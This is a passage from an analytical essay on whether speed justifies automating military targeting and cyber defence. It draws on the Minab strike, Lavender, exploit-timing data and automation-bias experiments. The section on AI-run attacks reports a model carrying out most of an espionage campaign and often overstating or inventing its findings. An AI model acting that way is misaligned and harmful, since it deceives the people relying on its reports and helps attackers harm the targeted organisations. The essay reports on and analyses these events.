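No fuller official account has followed. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. That month, CNN revealed that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation when O'Connor wrote about them on 26 November.

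### Old data, or no time to check it?

Some accounts blame people and their records. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They thought the compound was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and that it had probably come from a list the military had built up over decades. Lawyers scrutinise such lists, and reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The former officers said the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, and thought AI might have prevented the mistake because it can search far more material than people can. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

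The US military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, using old maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one on misidentified people in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

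Others think the question of whether AI made the mistake is too narrow. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers make judgements. Just Security suggests one way this could happen. If Maven took in the old label without checking it, the label would have appeared in a modern targeting package and looked more trustworthy than it was. Feldstein asks whether reviewers had the time or inclination to find out how old the information was.

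The dates support the first view of where the error came from. When the war began, the label was about ten years out of date and the analyst's note was more than six years old. The military had years to correct the entry, and no Iranian action prevented it from doing so.

The reason nobody caught the error in the final days is less clear. Klare writes that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, whereas Albergotti's sources describe a standing list that reviewers would have looked at again. If Klare is right, the reviewers may have had little time, but even 14 minutes is enough to compare a recent satellite image with an old one, or to look at an online map, if somebody requires it. American doctrine includes an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting. One former senior intelligence official told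 the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out.

Speed makes bad records more dangerous even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose one target in 500 is a civilian site with an outdated military label that nobody catches. An attacker making 100 strikes a day hits such a site about once every five days, while one making 1,000 hits two a day. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

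The Pentagon had also removed some safeguards before the war. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked top commanders about cutting a programme meant to prevent civilian harm. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that they all wanted to keep it intact and that Hegseth gutted it anyway. By August 2026 the department was considering partially restoring it. Neither a fast enemy nor fast software forced Hegseth to cut the programme, whether or not it would have saved the school.

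On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Feldstein, from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university. None was from the Pentagon, so CENTCOM did not have to explain at the hearing how it had reviewed its targets.

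### Twenty seconds for a name in Gaza

An April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine gives a more specific account of review time, from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

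The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The directives do not directly contradict the officer's figure of 20 seconds, because they can require an independent examination without ensuring that it is thorough. Neither account includes records of how long reviews usually took.

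If the reports are accurate, the false label in the American strike on Minab came from a neglected database, while in Gaza the Lavender software produced the false labels itself. The number of people on Lavender's list depended on how high a rating the army required. An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male would miss nearly all of these errors, since almost everyone on the list would be male. Experiments on human reviewers are needed to show whether a longer look would catch many more.

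The short reviews seem to have been unnecessary. One person could give all 37,000 names 20 seconds each in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Twenty people working 12 hours a day could give each name ten minutes in 26 days. A proper investigation might take two hours per suspect, which would need 200 people for a month at the same hours. That is a lot of trained analysts, but the limit is then how many the army assigns.

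Because fighters move, an army that wants to hit one at a particular address may have only minutes to act. But a person's membership of Hamas doesn't change from minute to minute. Analysts can check it beforehand, just as a captain can set the conditions for automatic fire in advance, so that only the location is left to confirm at the last moment.

### Did the enemy set the pace?

Iran did impose real deadlines in some cases. Cooper said that Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the early days of the fighting. A mobile launcher that drives off ten minutes after firing will escape if approval takes an hour, and it may fire again at a city or a base. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that by 10 March Iranian missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent and drone attacks by 83 per cent. Fast strikes on launchers may have contributed, although Iran may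 also have been saving its weapons. The argument from speed applies well to these targets, but no public count shows how many of the 13,000 they made up.

An attacker also has good reason to strike many fixed sites at once at the start of a war, before the defender can move people and equipment out of them. The strikes must be fast, but staff don't have to rush their review of the targets beforehand. The United States and Israel chose the date, so their staffs could have checked the opening targets over the preceding weeks. CSET notes that American planners already prepare routine air missions on a 72-hour timeline.

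Iran's speed explains less of the pace of targeting later in the campaign. The White House count includes 1,450 industrial targets, about 11 per cent of the total. A factory will usually still be there after another day of checking. If it makes missiles, waiting may allow it to produce more, but the attacker can weigh that against the risk of hitting the wrong building. Cooper said that AI helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Boyd recommended seeking that advantage, but an army can want it without needing it to avoid defeat.

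Commanders' demand for targets seems to have pushed the pace as well. Shanahan said at the Council on Foreign Relations event that in every American war, after about two weeks of working through the prepared list, people start demanding more targets. Some of Abraham's sources described the same pressure in Gaza. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target" in Iran, yet by the White House's count American forces then struck another 7,500 targets in less than four weeks. By July CENTCOM was running short of targets rather than time to check them. Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that month that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites.

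## How much of network defence is left to machines?

Network defenders have less time to decide than staff checking the file on a factory in Iran, which stays where it is. An intruder chooses when to start and can reach the next machine while the defender is still reading the alert. For this reason, spam filters and antivirus programs have acted without human approval for decades.

Speed is a stronger argument for automation in network defence than in physical combat. No weapon has to travel, so an attack can run as fast as computers exchange messages, and one attacker can try thousands of targets at once. There is also good evidence that some attackers let machines run the whole attack cycle, which people who make the argument usually just assume. And if a defender's software blocks the wrong connection, someone can usually restore it a minute later.

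### How soon do attackers use a new flaw?

Software makers fix security flaws with patches, and attackers try to exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the patch. The Cipher Brief's essay cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of how quickly attackers do this. Tom's Hardware reports that the tracker's mean time from discovery of a flaw to its exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028.

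These figures are unreliable. In an early description of its method, Zero Day Clock counted demonstration code posted online as an exploit, even if nobody had used it in an attack. The tracker later excluded such code. In a critique titled *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026), a blogger who works on a commercial database of flaws, found that the site still defined its measure both as the time to a confirmed attack and as the time until an exploit is available. Few organisations recorded attacks systematically in 2018, when the series begins, and a flaw's official publication date often differs from the day it became public.

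The company VulnCheck looks only for evidence of real attacks. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws added to the company's list of known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23 per cent of the flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29 per cent.

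By contrast, Resilient Cyber puts the Zero Day Clock's median for 2024 at four hours. Part of the gap may come from how each source groups its flaws. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only now started to exploit. If the Clock groups flaws by year of publication, its figures for recent years include only flaws that attackers exploited quickly, because a flaw published in 2026 cannot yet have gone two years without an attack.

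A third figure comes from Mandiant, Google's security firm, which investigates break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days for 2025, so on average attacks began a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But a few very early attacks can pull a mean down far. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, although defenders had five days to patch nine of the ten.

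| Source | Measure | Latest figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | Mean, discovery to exploitation | Just over 1 day (2026) | Inconsistent definitions, thin early data |
| Garrity | Median, publication to known attack | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Misses attacks nobody has reported |
| Kutscher | Mean, patch to attack | −7 days (2025) | A few early attacks can dominate |

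Removing the person who approves patches helps when attackers exploit a flaw soon after its patch is released. If they attack before a patch exists, there is nothing to approve, and defenders have to contain the intruder instead. If they attack months later, a person has plenty of time to approve the patch. The number of flaws for which faster approval helps seems fairly steady. Garrity found about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much as in 2024 and 2025, although the total number of published flaws had grown sharply.

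Later data are more worrying. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that in August 2026 Google counted 22 flaws that attackers had exploited before the maker knew of them, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026. One month does not establish a trend, but Garrity's figures end in June, so they would not show a change over the summer.

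The US government has shortened its deadlines without taking people out of the process. In June 2026 the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to prioritise patches by risk and warned that AI may leave them less time to react (CISA, 2026). The most dangerous flaws must be fixed within three days, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). A ten-minute approval takes up about 0.2 per cent of that time, far less than finding every affected machine, testing the patch and arranging downtime.

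### How soon does an intruder spread?

Once an intruder is inside a network, the time scale drops from days to minutes. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their movement onto another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65 per cent increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The figures cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, and the company sells products that promise a fast response.

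A defender who notices a typical break-in within a minute can spend ten minutes investigating and still disconnect the machine in time, but only software could act soon enough against the fastest intruder.

Mandiant's 22 seconds is the median time between one criminal group's break-in and the hand-off to a second group. Headlines make it easy to confuse with the previous figure, but it is a different measurement. The median was over eight hours in 2022 and has fallen sharply, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. In one case that Help Net Security describes, the second group's members became active about 70 minutes later.

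Slow detection is often a bigger problem than slow approval. Kutscher reports that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone discovered them, and 122 days in espionage cases. Software allowed to disconnect machines without approval would not have helped during that time unless it had also recognised the intruder.

### Attackers who leave the work to AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of what to steal.

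The attackers kept a person involved in the decisions they cared about, which slowed them only slightly. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Skipping the review would have shortened the operation by only a few per cent, and it would have been risky because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them.

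A year later, on 16 November 2026, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had run what its analysts believe is the first attack without a human in the loop at any stage. The targets appear to have included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) does not attribute the attack to a state. Otto notes that the tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces, which would suit a criminal better than a spy. In a separate attack, a criminal used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

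### Why software may block but not strike back

Defenders routinely let software block connections but leave the decision to counterattack to senior officials. Speed cannot explain the difference, since software could launch a counterattack as quickly as it blocks a connection.

| Action | Who typically decides | How easily can people undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Software | In seconds | Users of one connection |
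| Isolate a machine | Software for laptops, a person for vital servers | In minutes | Its user, and anyone who depends on it |
| Install a patch | Software for routine patches, a person for vital systems | Often, but not if the machine won't start | Potentially every machine with that program |
| Shut down a service | A person | In hours | Everyone who uses it |
| Strike back | Senior officials | Often impossible | Outsiders, perhaps in another country |

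The Cipher Brief's essay proposes sorting decisions this way, by whether people can reverse an action and how far its effects spread. A little arithmetic shows why these matter so much. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the damage an intruder would do while a person reviews it, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average when:

p × D > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + D)

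If isolating a laptop by mistake would cost $100 in lost work, and waiting for a review would allow $20,000 of damage, software should act even when the chance of an intrusion is only 0.5 per cent. Shutting down an army's supply system by mistake might cost $2 million, against $500,000 of damage during a review, so the chance would need to be at least 80 per cent. If intruders become faster and the damage doubles to $1 million, that threshold falls to 67 per cent. With the slower intruder, a good backup system that cut the cost of a mistaken shutdown to $100,000 would lower the threshold from 80 to 17 per cent. In this example, making the action easier to reverse strengthens the case for delegation more than a much faster opponent does.

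Automating an action that can't be undone may still be justified if delay could cause enough damage. For example, a ship's crew can't call back shells fired by its Phalanx gun, but they may lose the ship if they wait to fire.

The harm from a mistake also depends on how often the software repeats it. Disconnecting one laptop is a nuisance, but disconnecting 10,000 because of one bad rule effectively shuts down the organisation. A sensible advance delegation would therefore limit how many machines the software may isolate in an hour without human approval. Even a disconnection that an operator can reverse in a minute can do permanent harm, for example if a hospital patient needed the computer during that minute.

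Striking back is poorly suited to automation. Attackers commonly work through other people's computers, so an automatic counterattack might disable a university or a clinic, and it could provoke an automatic reply. Edward Snowden, who leaked secret files from the US National Security Agency, raised this objection in 2014 to an agency programme called MonsterMind, which by his account could strike back without human involvement.

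### What military defenders automate

In 2023 the head of US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, compared automation to an aircraft's autopilot and said running a network that way was "not scary" (Demarest 2023, *US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities*). Her successor, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, is more cautious about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He said in October 2026 that all work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" for now (Ceder 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). A governance board decides, task by task, whether an agent may work unsupervised.

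People may have less control than the phrase suggests. Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. If the agents act between check-ins without approval, people are on the loop at best. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what takes an analytic support officer six months, so the temptation to loosen control further is obvious.

*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes how the command gives AI agents more freedom in stages. A task force trains agents for the roles in a human cyber protection team, runs them on an isolated test network, and then lets them onto the Army's real one. Staff check and retrain the agents and "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Eubank said no agent had strayed yet.

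The Army wants to go further with Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that carry out defensive actions automatically. Its requirements, reported in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), closely match the reversibility test. Administrators must be able to set how confident the system has to be before each level of response, stop pending high-level actions within seconds, and undo commands. The system must also record every action. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Another official warned that badly secured agents would give attackers something new to hijack.

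Among US allies, Britain has automated blocking on a national scale. Since 2017 its National Cyber Security Centre, a civilian agency, has run a service that stops public-sector computers from connecting to known malicious internet addresses.

The condition of its networks slows the Pentagon down, as does human approval. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of those networks, said in September 2026 that decades of delayed maintenance had left them in "potential peril" (*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*). In November he added that the military could not reach the necessary speed without standardising how it builds its networks (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). An agent can't quickly patch a machine if the machine is missing from the inventory or is so old that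 no patch exists.

### Machines that write the patch

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested how much of the repair work software can do. In the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. A patch had to stop the attack and leave the program working.

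Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80 per cent. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. On average, a task took 45 minutes and cost about $152. AI has improved a great deal since then, so such systems can probably do better now.

The contest did not test installing patches on millions of different computers. A patch can pass every test its author thought of and still fail on a machine with an unusual setting. Someone has to decide how many machines receive the patch before anyone knows whether it will work on all of them.

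### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its security software on Windows computers around the world. The rules required the software to check a 21st piece of data, but the software supplied only 20. It read past the end of the list, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

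A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments, though no AI or attacker was involved.

The company had an automatic check, but the checking program contained a mistake and passed the file. Earlier rules had never made the software look at the 21st item, so their success was no evidence that this one would work. Loading the finished file onto one ordinary Windows computer would have exposed the fault at once. Sending it first to a few thousand customers and waiting a quarter of an hour would have contained the damage. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software to guard against such faults, but that setting did not apply to detection rules.

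CrowdStrike could easily reverse its own action by replacing one file. But computers that crashed on startup often could not download the replacement, so technicians had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand, which took some organisations days.

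## Can a person who approves in seconds catch the machine's mistakes?

People who approve a machine's proposals are there to stop its errors, like CrowdStrike's automatic check, and armed forces usually present them as the main safeguard. Their approval makes a system safer only if they reject the proposals that are wrong. To do so, they need evidence that doesn't come from the machine, enough time to weigh it, and the freedom to refuse.

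### What a reviewer needs

An officer who sees only a red symbol and a recommendation can't tell whether the symbol is right. More sources help only if they don't share the same mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No software was involved, but the intercepts had led everyone to expect an enemy, so the later reports may not have been independent of them.

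Reviewers' freedom to refuse depends largely on the organisation. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that standard procedures could tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Errors would then get through even if no reviewer was biased. Reviewers may also need to refuse proposals that are correct. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, as Shereshevsky (2026) notes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. A traditional staff might find 100 such targets in a year, while software could find 50 a day. If reviewers may consider only whether a target is lawful, they can't refuse to attack a lawful one.

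A small calculation shows how much time pressure can matter. The rates are illustrative:

errors that pass = proposals × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If a machine proposes 1,000 strikes and 5 per cent are wrong, 50 errors would go through without human review. Reviewers with ample time who catch 60 per cent of the errors would let 20 through. If they catch only 10 per cent under time pressure, they would remove five and let 45 through. In both cases, the records would show human approval for every strike carried out.

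Reviewers can also reject correct proposals. If they reject a tenth of the 950 correct ones, they lose 95 real targets, which in air defence could be missiles that nobody shoots at.

### How readily people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is easy to produce in a laboratory. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with a non-military sample of 135 people. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot also gave an answer, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent.

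These participants could think for as long as they liked once the image had returned, but they had only their own memory to check, so the extra time was of little use.

Experts also accept wrong suggestions when they have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The 60 per cent catch rate in the calculation looks optimistic compared with these results.

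The largest experiment on a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it 23 per cent of the time. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, so this figure isn't an error rate.

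People with moderate familiarity with AI switched to the AI's answer most often, up to 29 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the least familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overestimate it. This is a reason to doubt that a short introductory course would make soldiers better reviewers.

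In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Of all the rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9 per cent. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent.

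Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right while the public got 52 per cent, little better than chance. People who are guessing have no strong reason to prefer their own answer. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar to everyone.

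### Does less time make reviewers worse?

The aircraft experiments can't isolate the effect of the time limit, because their rounds also varied how much of the aircraft was visible. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, varied only the time limit. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a system they knew was 92.3 per cent accurate, and answered again.

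Participants changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of the two-second trials and 14.8 per cent of the ten-second trials. Since the system was usually right, this helped them, especially when they had least time. When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced their accuracy by 44 per cent at two seconds, 45 per cent at five and 31 per cent at ten. This pattern suggests that hurried people miss more of the machine's errors, but it was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

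Participants also seem to have been poor at telling good advice from bad, and their confidence in their own answer mattered far more than whether the system was right. Those who had only guessed changed their answer to match the system in 30 per cent of cases when it was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong. Those who felt sure did so in 6.7 per cent of cases, whether it was right or wrong.

A study of medical specialists also had mixed results. For *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of the 280 estimates made with the countdown and 19 of the 280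 made without it, about 7 per cent each. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. This suggests that time pressure made the mistakes larger but no more frequent, though 19 cases per condition may be too few to tell.

Earlier research conflicts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of the same experiment, cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. The fall from 60 to 10 per cent in the calculation is much steeper than anything these experiments measured. But none of them tested anything like a missile attack, or gave people so little time that they couldn't look at the evidence at all and could catch an error only by luck.

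### When people reject good advice

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of it, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Participants used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. The team found no automation bias.

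This is hard to reconcile with the report that an Israeli officer spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender listed. Kahn and colleagues consider reports of this kind likely incorrect. The finding and the report could both be true, since people may take more care in a study than in a war. The experiment also compared approval rates for two sources of information, which doesn't show how many wrong targets people caught.

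Senior American officers are wary as well. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in AI in randomly varied wartime scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when people and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most civilian casualties. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems with no human to hold accountable, which could still mean almost 50 errors in 1,000 strikes. The officers were judging hypothetical systems, and an officer who distrusts AI in a survey may still approve its proposals when tired on duty.

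The West Point study seems to overstate how often people rejected correct advice. It puts the figure at 44 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45 per cent for the public, far higher than the rate at which either group followed wrong advice. These figures seem to include every round in which correct advice left the answer unchanged, even if the answer was already right. The cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, so about 258 had correct advice. If 77 per cent of their first answers were right, as they were during practice, correct advice could have improved about 59 answers, and the cadets changed 29. Wrong advice could have spoiled about 199 correct answers, and it spoiled 20. On this rough estimate, the cadets accepted half of the useful advice and a tenth of the harmful advice, which is fairly good judgement.

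Together, the experiments suggest that people follow a machine too readily when they are unsure, can't check the answer and have seen the machine be right before. They are more likely to reject good advice when they feel sure of their own answer or when approval would kill civilians. Holbrook and colleagues found a little of this caution even in their simulation, where people who first identified civilians were less willing to change their minds than people who first identified enemies.

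That caution may fail when it matters most. If a wrong label hides the civilians, as at the school in Minab, the expected harm looks low and the reviewer sees no reason for extra care.

### What long periods of monitoring do to people

The cadets' test took about 12 minutes, while a real operator may watch a system for months. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. In his classic study of attention, people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more jumps within the first half hour. Hawley's experience with Patriot crews fits this finding.

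Reliable machines make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A better machine can still be worth having. Suppose its error rate falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and reviewers who rarely see a mistake now catch only 20 per cent of them. Four errors in 1,000 pass, compared with 20 before. But if the enemy introduces a new decoy and the error rate returns to 5 per cent, the same inattentive reviewers let 40 through. (These rates are illustrative too.)

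Lisanne Bainbridge's classic *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains the loss of skill that Hawley also described. Automation leaves people to step in when something unusual happens, but takes away the routine work that kept them in practice. In recent experiments, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the beginners did, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. An army whose junior analysts only ever approve a machine's proposals may have no senior analysts with that kind of experience in ten years.

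People can also learn to repeat a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and they carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. Switching off faulty software may therefore not be enough to restore a reviewer's independent judgment.

### Which remedies have been tested?

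Researchers have tested more informative displays, with encouraging but incomplete results. When the Israeli participants received more detail about a proposed strike, they became as willing to approve the software's proposals as the human officers'. The study's abstract says that explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. These results are useful if the problem is unjustified distrust, but they don't show that people caught more errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made users check the output themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring software, found that decisions depended on how thoroughly people verified the recommendations.

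Asking reviewers for their own answer first isn't a sufficient safeguard. All the participants in the drone and face-matching experiments answered before they saw the machine's advice, and many still abandoned correct answers.

Another option is to tell reviewers how far to trust the system. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. In the matched public sample, the description made almost no difference. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment both kinds of adviser were right or wrong at random, so the description was uninformative. A manufacturer's exaggerated claim could mislead attentive officers in the same way. None of these experiments tested a separate estimate of uncertainty for each target, which reviewers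 could use to decide where to spend their time.

A second reviewer can catch many of the errors the first misses, provided the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 60 per cent of the 50 errors, eight get past both. If each catches 10 per cent, about 40 do. If both read the same screen and believe the same false label, the second reviewer doesn't help.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, found signs of this problem with 17 people who classified objects from a simulated drone. Their accuracy fell to 50 per cent when a wrong AI cue appeared at once and to 61 per cent when it came after a delay. The researchers then combined the individual answers into simulated groups of eight. The groups reached 100 per cent accuracy with delayed wrong cues but only 74 per cent with instant ones, because so many members had made the same mistake.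 The instant AI was also less accurate than the delayed one, so speed may not be the only cause. Still, eight people who see the machine's answer immediately may catch far fewer of its mistakes than eight people who judge independently.

Checking a random sample of approved proposals afterward avoids the time limit. A separate team could investigate 100 of them for a day each, using sources the first reviewers didn't have. If 45 errors had passed, the sample would contain four or five on average, enough for a commander to see that the review was failing. Sampling can't undo a strike, and a small sample would often miss a rare kind of error. None of these experiments tested this method.

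Commanders could also slip known false proposals into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, provided the system blocks any strikes approved by mistake. Airport security similarly adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Such tests measure the catch rate directly and give people who rarely see a real error some practice in finding one.

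## Does the side that decides faster win?

The argument from speed starts from the belief that the slower side loses. An armed force that holds this belief will give up the time needed to check a machine's proposals properly. Researchers have measured how much faster software makes certain military decisions, but they have far less evidence on whether the faster side wins.

### When the first hit ends the fight

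The case for speed is strongest in a duel. Suppose two aircraft take turns firing, each shot has the same chance *p* of hitting, and the first hit ends the fight. The side that fires first either hits at once, or both sides miss and they start again. Its chance of winning, *W*, is therefore:

W = p + (1 − p)² × W, which gives W = 1 ÷ (2 − p)

A side that is faster throughout also fires more often, so in the last column of the table it fires two shots for each one its opponent fires.

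| Chance that a shot hits | Wins if it only fires first | Wins if it fires first and twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 70% |
| 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |

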